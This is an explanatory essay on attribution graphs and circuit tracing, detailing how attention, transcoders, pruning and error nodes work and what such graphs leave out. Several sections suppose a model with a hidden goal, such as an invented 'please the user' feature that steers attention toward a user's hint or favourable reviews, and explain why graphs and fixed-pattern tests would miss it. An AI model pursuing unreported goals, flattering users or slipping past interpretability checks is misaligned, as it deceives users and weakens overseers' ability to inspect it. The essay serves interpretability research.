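# Attention in attribution graphs: what circuit tracing leaves unexplained, and whether a model's goals could lie there

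## How attention works and how an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one particular output. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, many of which people can name, and its arrows show how strongly each piece influenced the next. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand. It took its current form in March 2025, when a team at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which included graphs for a small research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs show what information a model moved from one part of a text to another, but they don't explain why it attended to that part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,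 2025) filled part of that gap in July 2025. The problem is still open, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

One reason to look for goals inside a model is that asking the model may not reveal them. A model writes explanations of its own behaviour like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing in that process forces them to match the computation behind the behaviour, so they can be false. Evidence of an unreported goal would have to come from the model's behaviour or its internal activity, and an attribution graph that omits part of the internal activity might also omit the goal.

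### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Transformers, the usual kind of language model, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the example used here, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a special marker for capital letters, so "DAG" is a single token, and the model had to produce it in one step.

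The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position then has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream does no processing itself. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer writes stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. Because it is a sum, one can also split it into the parts each layer contributed, and attribution graphs depend on this.

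Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The second, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes the vector at each position without access to any other position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens. In the acronym prompt, the final position holds only "N". The initials D, A and G have to come from three earlier words, and only attention can move them there.

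### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Take a head at position i, and call the residual stream vector there xᵢ. The head multiplies xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, qᵢ. At every position j that it can see (in these models, its own position and all earlier ones) it multiplies the vector xⱼ by another matrix, W_K, to get a key, kⱼ. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key:

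sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The score is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. (Implementations usually also divide it by the square root of the number of entries in the key; Elhage and colleagues leave this constant out, and it makes no difference to what follows.) A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one over all visible positions m:

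Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

These weights are the attention pattern. Finally the head applies a matrix W_V to the vector at each position, takes the average according to the weights, and applies an output matrix W_O:

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

As an invented example, suppose that a head at the final position of the acronym prompt gives "Digital" a score of 3, "Analytics" 1 and "Group" 0, and ignore the other tokens. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the score of "Group" rises to 3, the weight on "Digital" drops to about 0.47, although its own score hasn't changed. The weights always sum to 1, so how much a head moves from one word also depends on the scores of all the others.

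W_Q and W_K appear only in the scores, always as the product W_Qᵀ W_K. This product, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_O and W_V appear only in the output, as the product W_O W_V. This product, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from a position it attends to. In the example, the QK circuit has to pick out "Digital" among the words before the bracket, and the OV circuit has to carry over information about its first letter.

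Both vectors in the score formula contain whatever earlier layers have written, so a query can depend on more than the current word. It may reflect an instruction that an earlier head fetched from the start of the text, or an intermediate result that an MLP computed a few layers before. Elhage and colleagues found that this separates two-layer attention models from one-layer models, since the second layer's attention patterns can build on the first layer's output. If a goal were to act on a model by steering what the model attends to, it would enter the computation through these queries and keys. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key computation according to a token's position. In those models, as Kamath and colleagues note, the scores also depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream.

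Because the two circuits use separate matrices, one can study them separately. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run is used to record the attention pattern of every head. In the second, the recorded patterns replace those computed from the queries and keys, and the output is the same. They call this freezing attention patterns. In the small models they studied, which have attention layers but no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because each head now only adds up linearly transformed vectors in fixed proportions. Large models also have MLPs, which are nonlinear, so freezing attention patterns is not enough to make them linear.

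### Features and transcoders

The obvious way to read an MLP is neuron by neuron, and it mostly fails. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Sparse dictionary learning tries to undo the spreading. Researchers train a second network, much wider than the layer it studies, to re-express the layer's activations h. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

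z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The function f keeps activations from going negative and, in most versions, sets weak ones to zero; b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Training rewards close reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. There are often at least thirty-two times as many features as entries in the original vector. A row of W_enc is the direction a feature reads, and a column of W_dec is the direction it writes. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. The labels are judgements, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that they are usually much coarser than the feature's behaviour.

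The second network can be a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, depending on the purpose. An SAE reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. It gives a readable list of the features present at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how the MLP turns one such list into the next. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. The only nonlinear step left is the one that determines whether each feature is active.

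Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of all layers k up to and including ℓ write there:

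ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) write across layers because models often repeat the same step in successive layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing the same signal to the next. The CLT graph collapses them into features at layer 1, which makes the path easier to read. But it omits an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. If the original model really works that way, the CLT graph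 is less faithful to it.

### From the model to a graph

To build a graph for one prompt, researchers first run the original model on it and record the activations, attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which are the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. They then replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction. This alone gives a poor copy of the model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, and small errors grow from layer to layer. To correct this, researchers subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output at every layer and position, and add the difference back in as a constant, called the error. Finally, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

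The result is the local replacement model. Its activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the chosen prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

The graph of this local model has four types of node:

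- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt
- features, one for each active feature at each position
- errors, the constants added back for what the transcoder failed to rebuild
- outputs, the logits of the most likely next tokens

Edges start at embeddings, features and errors, and they end at features and outputs. No edge leads into an error node, so a trace that reaches one stops there; the errors are large enough to matter in practice. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is the activation of the source times a linear weight:

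edge(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

For features in neighbouring layers and at different positions, the linear weight is easy to write out. Let dₛ be the direction the source writes, eₜ the direction the target reads, j the position of the source and i the position of the target. Leaving normalisation aside, and summing over the heads h of the layer in between,

w(s → t) = Σₕ Aʰᵢⱼ × (eₜᵀ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ dₛ)

The term in brackets measures how much of the source's signal the target picks up after the head's OV circuit has transformed it. This amount is scaled by the attention weight Aʰᵢⱼ, a number taken from the recorded run. Two features at the same position also have a direct connection, eₜᵀ dₛ, through the residual stream. When more layers lie between source and target, the signal can pass through several heads in turn, and w sums the products along all such routes. For a cross-layer feature, w also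 sums the contributions from every layer the feature writes to before the target.

The invented head described earlier put a weight of 0.84 on "Digital". If a feature for "digital" had activation 5 and the term in brackets were 0.5, the edge would be 5 × 0.84 × 0.5 = 2.1. If "Group" had scored as high as "Digital", the weight on "Digital" would have been 0.47 and the edge about 1.2. The graph contains the 2.1 but no information about how the tokens' scores produced the weight of 0.84.

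Fixing the attention patterns makes the interactions between nodes linear. A feature's pre-activation, which is its total input before the activation threshold is applied, is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature that responds to an upcoming "D" receives 2.1 from "Digital", 0.6 from an error node and −0.3 from another source, its pre-activation is 2.4, and each source has a definite share in it. If attention were free to vary, one feature might contribute to a query, another to a key and a third to the information that the head moves. The head's output would then depend on the product of the three and, through the softmax, on all the other positions, and a product has no unique division into parts that belong to each factor. Fixing attention also reduces the computation needed. Hanna and colleagues explain that a single backward pass from a target gives the exact direct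 effect of every earlier node on it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the choice as a standard division of labour, in which one first explains a model's behaviour given its attention patterns and treats the patterns as a second problem.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. To find the ones that do, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix N. An entry of N gives the share of a node's input that comes from one source directly; an entry of N² gives the share that comes through one intermediate node, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is then

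B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, since edges only ever run forward through the model. Each node gets a score for its influence on the output logits, weighted by their probabilities. The procedure keeps the top nodes that together carry about 80% of that influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains.

Because pruning uses absolute values, it keeps nodes that strongly suppress the answer as well as nodes that strongly promote it. The team describes the 80% threshold as arbitrary. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. For another acronym prompt, 27 nodes remained at a threshold of 70%, 55 at the default threshold, and 236 at 95%. A feature may be missing from a published graph only because it was pruned.

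Researchers outside Anthropic can do all of this on open models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library from Hanna and colleagues. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the same default thresholds and lists ready-made transcoders for models such as Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

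### The graph for "DAG"

The pruned graph for the acronym still has many features with overlapping roles. For instance, three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that it starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into supernodes. The resulting graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" excite features that promote D as the first letter of what comes next, "Analytics" does the same for A as the second letter, and "Group" for G as the third. These feed into features for saying "DA" and then "DAG", which raise the logit of the answer. Features that respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, also promote the output. The arrows from the words to the initials run through attention heads, whose OV circuits carry information from each word to the final position,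 where MLP features amplify it.

The team tested this interpretation on the original model by reversing the sign of a supernode's activations and measuring how other features changed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA". Suppressing the single feature for an A in second place hardly changed the output until the team made the suppression five times as strong. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of a feature's influence on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing that feature.

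These tests give fair support for the longer paths but less support than it seems for single arrows. The team kept the attention patterns fixed during the tests too, and they acknowledge that under this condition a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match what the graph predicts. Only indirect effects, two or more steps away, could have differed from the prediction.

In the graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer, even though it supplies the acronym's first letter, N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend, an effect that the graph's edges don't represent.

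## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed

If "National" acts mainly by changing where the heads attend, its effect is in the recorded attention weights, which the graph treats as constants and so does not explain. How much the graph misses this way depends on what goes into an attention score.

### The terms of a score

For a head at position i, the score of position j is xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit's matrix and xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If xᵢ is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' separate scores, and the same holds for xⱼ.

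Kamath and colleagues build on this property. They use an SAE to split the residual stream at each position into a constant offset b (the bias), the directions of the active features, and an error e for the part that the SAE failed to rebuild:

xᵢ = b + Σₖ aₖ(i) vₖ + eᵢ

Here aₖ(i) is the activation of feature k at position i, and vₖ is the direction that the feature writes. Writing xⱼ in the same way and multiplying out gives a score with five kinds of term:

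- query feature with key feature: Σₖ Σₗ aₖ(i) aₗ(j) vₖᵀ M vₗ
- query bias with key feature: Σₗ aₗ(j) bᵀ M vₗ
- query feature with key bias: Σₖ aₖ(i) vₖᵀ M b
- query bias with key bias: bᵀ M b
- errors: every product that includes eᵢ or eⱼ

A query feature and a key feature affect the score together only when both are active. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the interaction vₖᵀ M vₗ is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score, and removing either feature removes the whole 2.4. The product of the query bias and a key feature raises or lowers the score of certain content at position j, whatever the query position contains.

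The two terms with a key bias are the same at every position j, so they don't affect the attention pattern. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For the same reason, the sign of a score means little on its own. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated scores between SAE features in several open models and found that in Llama 3.1 8B the totals were negative at almost every layer. This is harmless if some scores are less negative than others.

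The bias can also vary with position, as in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studied a small model that writes simple stories. The paper subtracted the average activation at each position, which split the score into four terms, one for each pairing of an average or specific query with an average or specific key. The average-average term showed whether a head attends evenly or mostly to the last few tokens. The term for an average query and a specific key showed which tokens the head favours regardless of the query. The term for a specific query and an average key was usually so uniform across positions that it cancelled in the softmax.

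Most of the complexity comes from the number of feature pairs. With a hundred active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues say this quadratic growth is the main drawback of tracing attention. It may be less severe than it looks, because they found few strong interactions in the story model, and in the example they plotted, one pair far outweighed the rest. The number of directions each head can respond to is also limited. Lee and colleagues note that the rank of M is at most the length of the head's query and key vectors, which is much smaller than the length of the residual stream vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model these lengths are 64 and 768, so each head's scores depend on at most 64 independent directions on either side.

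### What an edge leaves out

An original attribution graph contains none of these terms. To see what that omits, let cⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ be the vector that a head would move from position j at full weight, so that its output is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ cⱼ. If the activation a of some feature changes slightly, the product rule gives the change in the output per unit of a:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (dcⱼ/da) + Σⱼ (dAᵢⱼ/da) cⱼ

The sum on the left is the change in what the head moves, and an edge measures the effect of that change on a later feature. The sum on the right is the change in where the head attends, which fixing the pattern sets to zero. If a feature affects only the head's query, the sum on the left is also zero, so the graph omits the feature's effect through this head.

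Differentiating the softmax shows how the positions compete:

dAᵢⱼ/da = Aᵢⱼ (dsᵢⱼ/da − Σₘ Aᵢₘ dsᵢₘ/da)

The weight on a position rises only if its score rises by more than the attention-weighted average rise across positions. Kamath and colleagues' extension of the original graphs restores the terms of each score, but they acknowledge that it doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, which depends on this competition between positions. To learn why a head did not attend somewhere else, a researcher still has to inspect the other positions' scores by hand.

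Edges also add up the contributions of different heads. If one head contributes 1.5 to an edge and another −0.5, the graph contains a single edge of 1.0. Two heads may also attend to the same word for unrelated reasons, and the edge is the same as if one head had contributed the whole amount. The number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, a signal that passes through at most one head at each layer can take 13⁵ = 371,293 combinations of heads, not counting the different positions it might pass through. This is why Kamath and colleagues changed how the graph is built so that each edge spans only one layer.

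With attention patterns held fixed, an attribution graph sometimes leaves out the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and breaks off at a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows where the name came from. The usual explanation of such copying is that a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, but the graph does not show that match. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The model chose option B, 1945, and the main path in the graph ran from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The team also found three features that seem to respond to correct answers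 in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They conclude that attribution graphs are essentially useless on many prompts of this type, and say they chose most of their published case studies so that attention would not be the crux.

Many researchers still hold attention patterns fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes graphs for models that process images as well as text, and it holds attention at the values recorded on the prompt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call the effects in their graphs exact, provided that the attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay fixed. They say that ignoring contributions to these quantities is often useful in practice. That is fair for many questions, but it is a bad assumption when the question is whether something in the model decides what to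 attend to.

### A decisive feature without an edge

Suppose a model reads a prompt with a task at position A and a hint about the user's preferred answer at position B. At the final position, one head gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. After the softmax, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the head attends mostly to the task.

Now suppose the final position also has a feature, with an activation of 4, that a researcher would label "please the user". A feature at B that responds to users' opinions has an activation of 1, and the two interact through the head's QK circuit with strength 0.5. Together they add 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 to B's score and nothing to A's. The scores are now 2 for A and 3 for B, so the attention weights are 0.27 for the task and 0.73 for the hint.

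Suppose also that each position adds 5 logits times its attention weight to its own answer. With the feature active, the hint's answer gets 3.66 logits and the task's answer gets 1.34. The difference of about 2.3 makes the hint's answer about ten times as likely as the task's. Without the feature the numbers swap, and the task's answer is about ten times as likely as the hint's.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, the hint has an edge of 3.66 to its answer and the task has an edge of 1.34 to its own answer. The "please the user" feature has no edge to either answer because it affected the output only through the attention weight of 0.73, which is held constant in the graph.

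Pruning may then delete the feature. A node with no outgoing edges has exactly zero influence on the output, so it would be among the first removed. This is an inference from the pruning rule, not a reported result. In a real model, such a feature would probably also write something that later MLP features read, giving it some outgoing edges. It might then survive pruning, but its score would reflect only its side effects.

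The usual checks wouldn't catch the omission. If researchers suppress the feature but keep the attention patterns fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their tests, the weights stay at 0.27 and 0.73 and the answer doesn't change. The result would wrongly support leaving the feature out of the graph. General measures of a graph's quality would also miss the omission. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the replacement score, which is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node. A new way of distributing active features across layers improved this score by 0.04, but the score counts only influence that runs along edges. A graph could get a perfect score and still contain no edge for the feature that reversed the answer. The simplest way to detect the feature is to suppress it while the model recomputes its attention, but researchers would have to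 suspect the feature already.

### Four places for a selection criterion

In the example, the selection criterion, which determines what part of the context a head attends to, is a single readable feature. The expansion of the score also allows other kinds of criteria, and an attribution graph shows something different for each.

An active feature at the query position, such as "please the user", can influence attention. If the feature is in the transcoder's dictionary, it can appear as a node with incoming edges that show what activated it, and only its effect on attention is missing. Liu and Deng found some evidence that such features exist. They looked for SAE features that, when acting as queries in some head, give over 95% of the simulated attention to ten other features, and found these "query specialists" at every depth in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They then removed features one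 at a time, each on the prompt where it was most active. Removing a specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing a similar feature that was not a specialist, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer and model. Single features can therefore strongly redirect the next layer's attention, but the test used the prompts most likely to produce a large effect, and it measured attention rather than the model's answers.

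An attribution graph can lack a node for information that is present at the query position. Suppose an early head copies an instruction from the start of the text to that position, and a later head uses it in its query. The instruction is in the residual stream there, but the graph's feature nodes all come from MLPs. Unless some MLP feature responds to the copied instruction, the graph has a node only for its source, many tokens earlier.

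An earlier layer can evaluate part of the context and mark the key position with the result, for later heads to use. The "correct answer" features in the World War II example seem to work this way. The mark can appear as a node in the graph, and its incoming edges may help explain how it arose. But it has an outgoing edge to the final position only if some head also moves the mark itself. If a head attended to 1945 because of the mark and then copied the letter B, the graph would show an edge from the letter but none from the mark. Liu and Deng looked for features of this kind, "key hubs" that attract attention from many queries. Removing them changed the attention paid to the marked position 9 to 37 times as much as removing comparable features did.

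An attention head's score includes the product of its query bias and each key feature, which does not depend on any query feature. If this term is large, the head favours some kind of content in every context, even if no active feature represents that preference. Kamath and colleagues found hints of this for names and for correct answers. An attribution graph can show the favoured content but not the preference, because its nodes represent activity on one prompt and the preference exists only in the weights.

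Weights do have the advantage of being the same for all prompts, so a researcher needs to examine them only once. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), an early attempt at this, studies GPT-2 on the task of working out which of several named people a sentence refers to. The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes M as a sum of terms σᵣ uᵣ vᵣᵀ, each pairing a query direction uᵣ with a key direction vᵣ. In some heads, these directions correlated with features of words that matter for the task. So a head's weights can contain readable information about what it selects, but a correlation on one well-studied task falls far short of a complete list of what a head attends to.

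Some of the score comes from the errors eᵢ and eⱼ, which contain whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and that could include a selection criterion. The original graph may have an error node at the right position, but nothing about the node would identify it as a criterion. The criterion may also be spread over many heads, each with a small share. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared GPT-2 with a version retrained to use fewer attention connections. Across ten pruned attribution graphs, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads to account for 90% of the attribution. Kamath and colleagues had the same difficulty in the Aunt Sally example. They had to change the input to between 3% and 10% of the heads to stop the copying, and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they fixed the patterns of the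 other heads, changing less than half as many was enough, so testing heads one at a time might wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

### Could a goal act through these choices?

The concern about goals depends on four premises:

1. A model's answer often depends on which parts of the context it draws on.
2. Attention scores determine which parts those are.
3. A goal could change the scores, either through the residual stream or through weights that training has shaped.
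4. The standard graph records no influence that runs through the scores, and tests with fixed patterns cannot detect any.

If all four hold, a goal could determine a model's answer although no edge in the graph represents its influence.

The premise about context matters more for some prompts than for others. In sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that act as lookup tables for pairs of digits, and heads only have to bring the numbers together. Choosing what to attend to matters more when the context contains conflicting evidence or instructions from several people. The premise about attention scores is nearly true by definition, except that MLPs can still discard what a head has moved. The premise about graphs follows from how researchers construct them, but it is true only of the original kind. Since July 2025, researchers have been able to recover the terms of an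 attention score, though the error terms remain.

The argument depends on the claim that a goal could change the attention scores. The mathematics allows this, but that is weak support, since it allows the scores to depend on almost any function of the residual stream that fits the head's rank. A head that prefers names has a selection criterion, but nobody would say that the model has the goal of attending to names. A criterion begins to look like a goal when it favours content because of the answer it leads to, in many different situations. That takes more computation than a single score can perform, so other parts of the model would have to do most of it and write the result where the head can use it.

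A query contains only what W_Q extracts from the residual stream. If a head attends to the task in one context and to the hint in another, and the keys are the same in both, then the queries must differ, and so must the residual stream at the query position. Any criterion that varies with context must therefore be represented in the model's activations, within the few dozen directions that the head can use. Researchers who know which head to examine have a small space to search. Rotary embeddings are an exception because they add positional information, but a preference for the most recent mention is a poor candidate for a goal.

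The reply is sound but limited. Information can be in the residual stream without appearing as a node in the graph, as the fetched instruction shows, or having a readable label. Liu and Deng separated features that clearly correspond to particular words from those that don't. In the Gemma 2 models, the features without a clear word took part more strongly in attention across most layers, though early layers of Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite. Clear correspondence to a word is a narrow test of meaning, but the result suggests that the features that steer attention may often be harder to label than average.

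An attention head could have a fixed preference for content that would please the user. Because the preference doesn't vary with context, nothing on the query side has to represent it. On the key side, something at each position must still distinguish such content from the rest, because the head can use only what is in the residual stream there. That distinguishing feature might have an innocent label, such as "the user's opinion", and a reader of the graph would have no reason to connect it to a goal. So the part of a goal that depends on context could be computed earlier and stored as features at those positions, while the preference for those features was fixed in the weights. The features would be detectable in principle, but finding the preference would take an analysis of the weights.

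If the criterion is in the reconstruction errors, the reply still implies that a representation exists, but not that anyone can read it. Spreading the work over many heads weakens the reply less, because the heads may all respond to the same feature, in which case one representation explains them all. But a standing preference spread thinly over many heads would be harder to find, since neither the activations nor any single head's weights would contain much of it.

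Another reply is that the graph does trace what happens after the selection. Whatever a head attends to, its OV circuit must move information from there, and this information must raise the probability of the answer. In the invented example, a reader who saw that the hint contributed 3.66 and the task only 1.34 would have good reason to ask why the model relied on the hint. This holds wherever the selection criterion is located, even if it is a standing preference or spread over many heads. Summing over heads even helps here, because small contributions from many heads add up to one large edge. The reply fails only when the selected information passes through error nodes.

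There is some evidence that goal-like representations can appear in graphs with fixed attention. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen 3 models to complete sentences such as one about a person who handles financial records. To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph contained features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely but had little effect on sentences that needed "a". However, a planned word is a modest sort of goal, and these features promote their words through other features, which is the kind of influence that edges represent. The experiment gives no information about goals that act only on attention.

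Seeing what a model selected also doesn't explain why. The same large edge from the hint would appear if the head preferred the latest sentence, or the most specific one. A head can also affect the output by giving some of the text very little attention. Suppose a model summarises ten product reviews, five favourable and five unfavourable, and a head would otherwise give each a weight of 0.1. A preference that adds 2 to the attention scores of the favourable reviews raises each of their weights to about 0.18 and lowers the others to about 0.02, so the favourable reviews get 88% of the attention. In the graph, real features of real reviews lead to a positive summary, and nothing is false or hidden behind an error node. The unfavourable reviews have edges about a seventh as large, which pruning may remove. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing the graph with the full prompt to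 see what was missing, which is much harder for a hundred pages of documents than for ten reviews.

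## Error nodes and how much of the model they leave unexplained

Fixing attention removes some influences from an attribution graph, but transcoder errors still appear in it, as nodes with arrows leading out and none leading in.

A graph has one error node for every MLP layer at every token position. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. In the original model each error had causes, since the MLP computed it from the residual stream along with the rest of its output. But the graph can't trace those causes, because only features have a linear formula that connects them to earlier nodes, and an error is just the difference between two recorded vectors. In the invented example of a feature with a pre-activation of 2.4, a reader could trace the 2.1 from "Digital" back to the prompt, but not the 0.6 from the error node.

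Sometimes almost nothing can be traced. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malicious software that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal-related features at the start of the reply. They think the transcoder did poorly because the text was too unlike its usual input.

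### How large the errors are

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7%. Both errors are measured relative to the size of the true MLP outputs and averaged over layers. Within each model, larger transcoders had smaller errors, but the error was higher for the more capable model even with three times as many features.

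Because of these errors, the uncorrected copy matched the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says only that those prompts came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. To leave out easy cases, Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match can be much better on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a network with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens in the paper's own task prompts.

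In the 50% test, the copy computes its own attention patterns. An error in one MLP can therefore change a later query or key and make a head attend to the wrong word, and the test result would reflect this.

### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the rescaled edges from pruning, where the absolute values of the edge weights into each node sum to one.

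The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The feature in the example above has inputs of 2.1, 0.6 and −0.3, whose absolute values add up to 3.0. The error node supplies 0.6 of that, so the feature's input is 80% complete.

The replacement score applies to whole paths. It is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at an input token rather than an error node, where the walk chooses each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share of the node's total incoming weight. The walk has to end at one or the other because no edges lead into either. This score is the stricter of the two because reaching an error node at any step counts as a failure.

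Ameisen and colleagues calculated both on unpruned graphs for 260 short pieces of text. They compared a cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model with a set of per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The difference in replacement scores comes mostly from path length. If each backward step has a 20% chance of ending at an error, a walk of 2.3 steps reaches a token with probability 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. With a 22% chance and 3.7 steps, the probability is about 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores. Cross-layer transcoders explain each step only slightly better, but they need fewer steps. That is a gain only if the skipped steps don't matter in the original model, and the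 Copenhagen example suggests that some of them might matter.

Published graphs are usually pruned, which lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 at a pruning threshold of 95% to 0.70 at the default of 80%.

The scores also vary widely between set-ups. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and got replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Their transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, which looks worse than the 11.5% error on the 18-layer model, so a smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph score across models. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, for reasons that are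 still unclear. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, count only grouped features, so they are not comparable with scores for a full graph.

Draye and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed and leave attention attribution to future work. Both scores count only error nodes as unexplained, so their graphs can be 95% complete without explaining any attention patterns.

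### How the local model responds to changes

The local replacement model matches the original on its own prompt by construction, so a fair test has to change something. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models at a single token position, either adding a random direction, adding the direction that a feature reads, or altering an earlier feature. They then compared the effects on activations in later layers.

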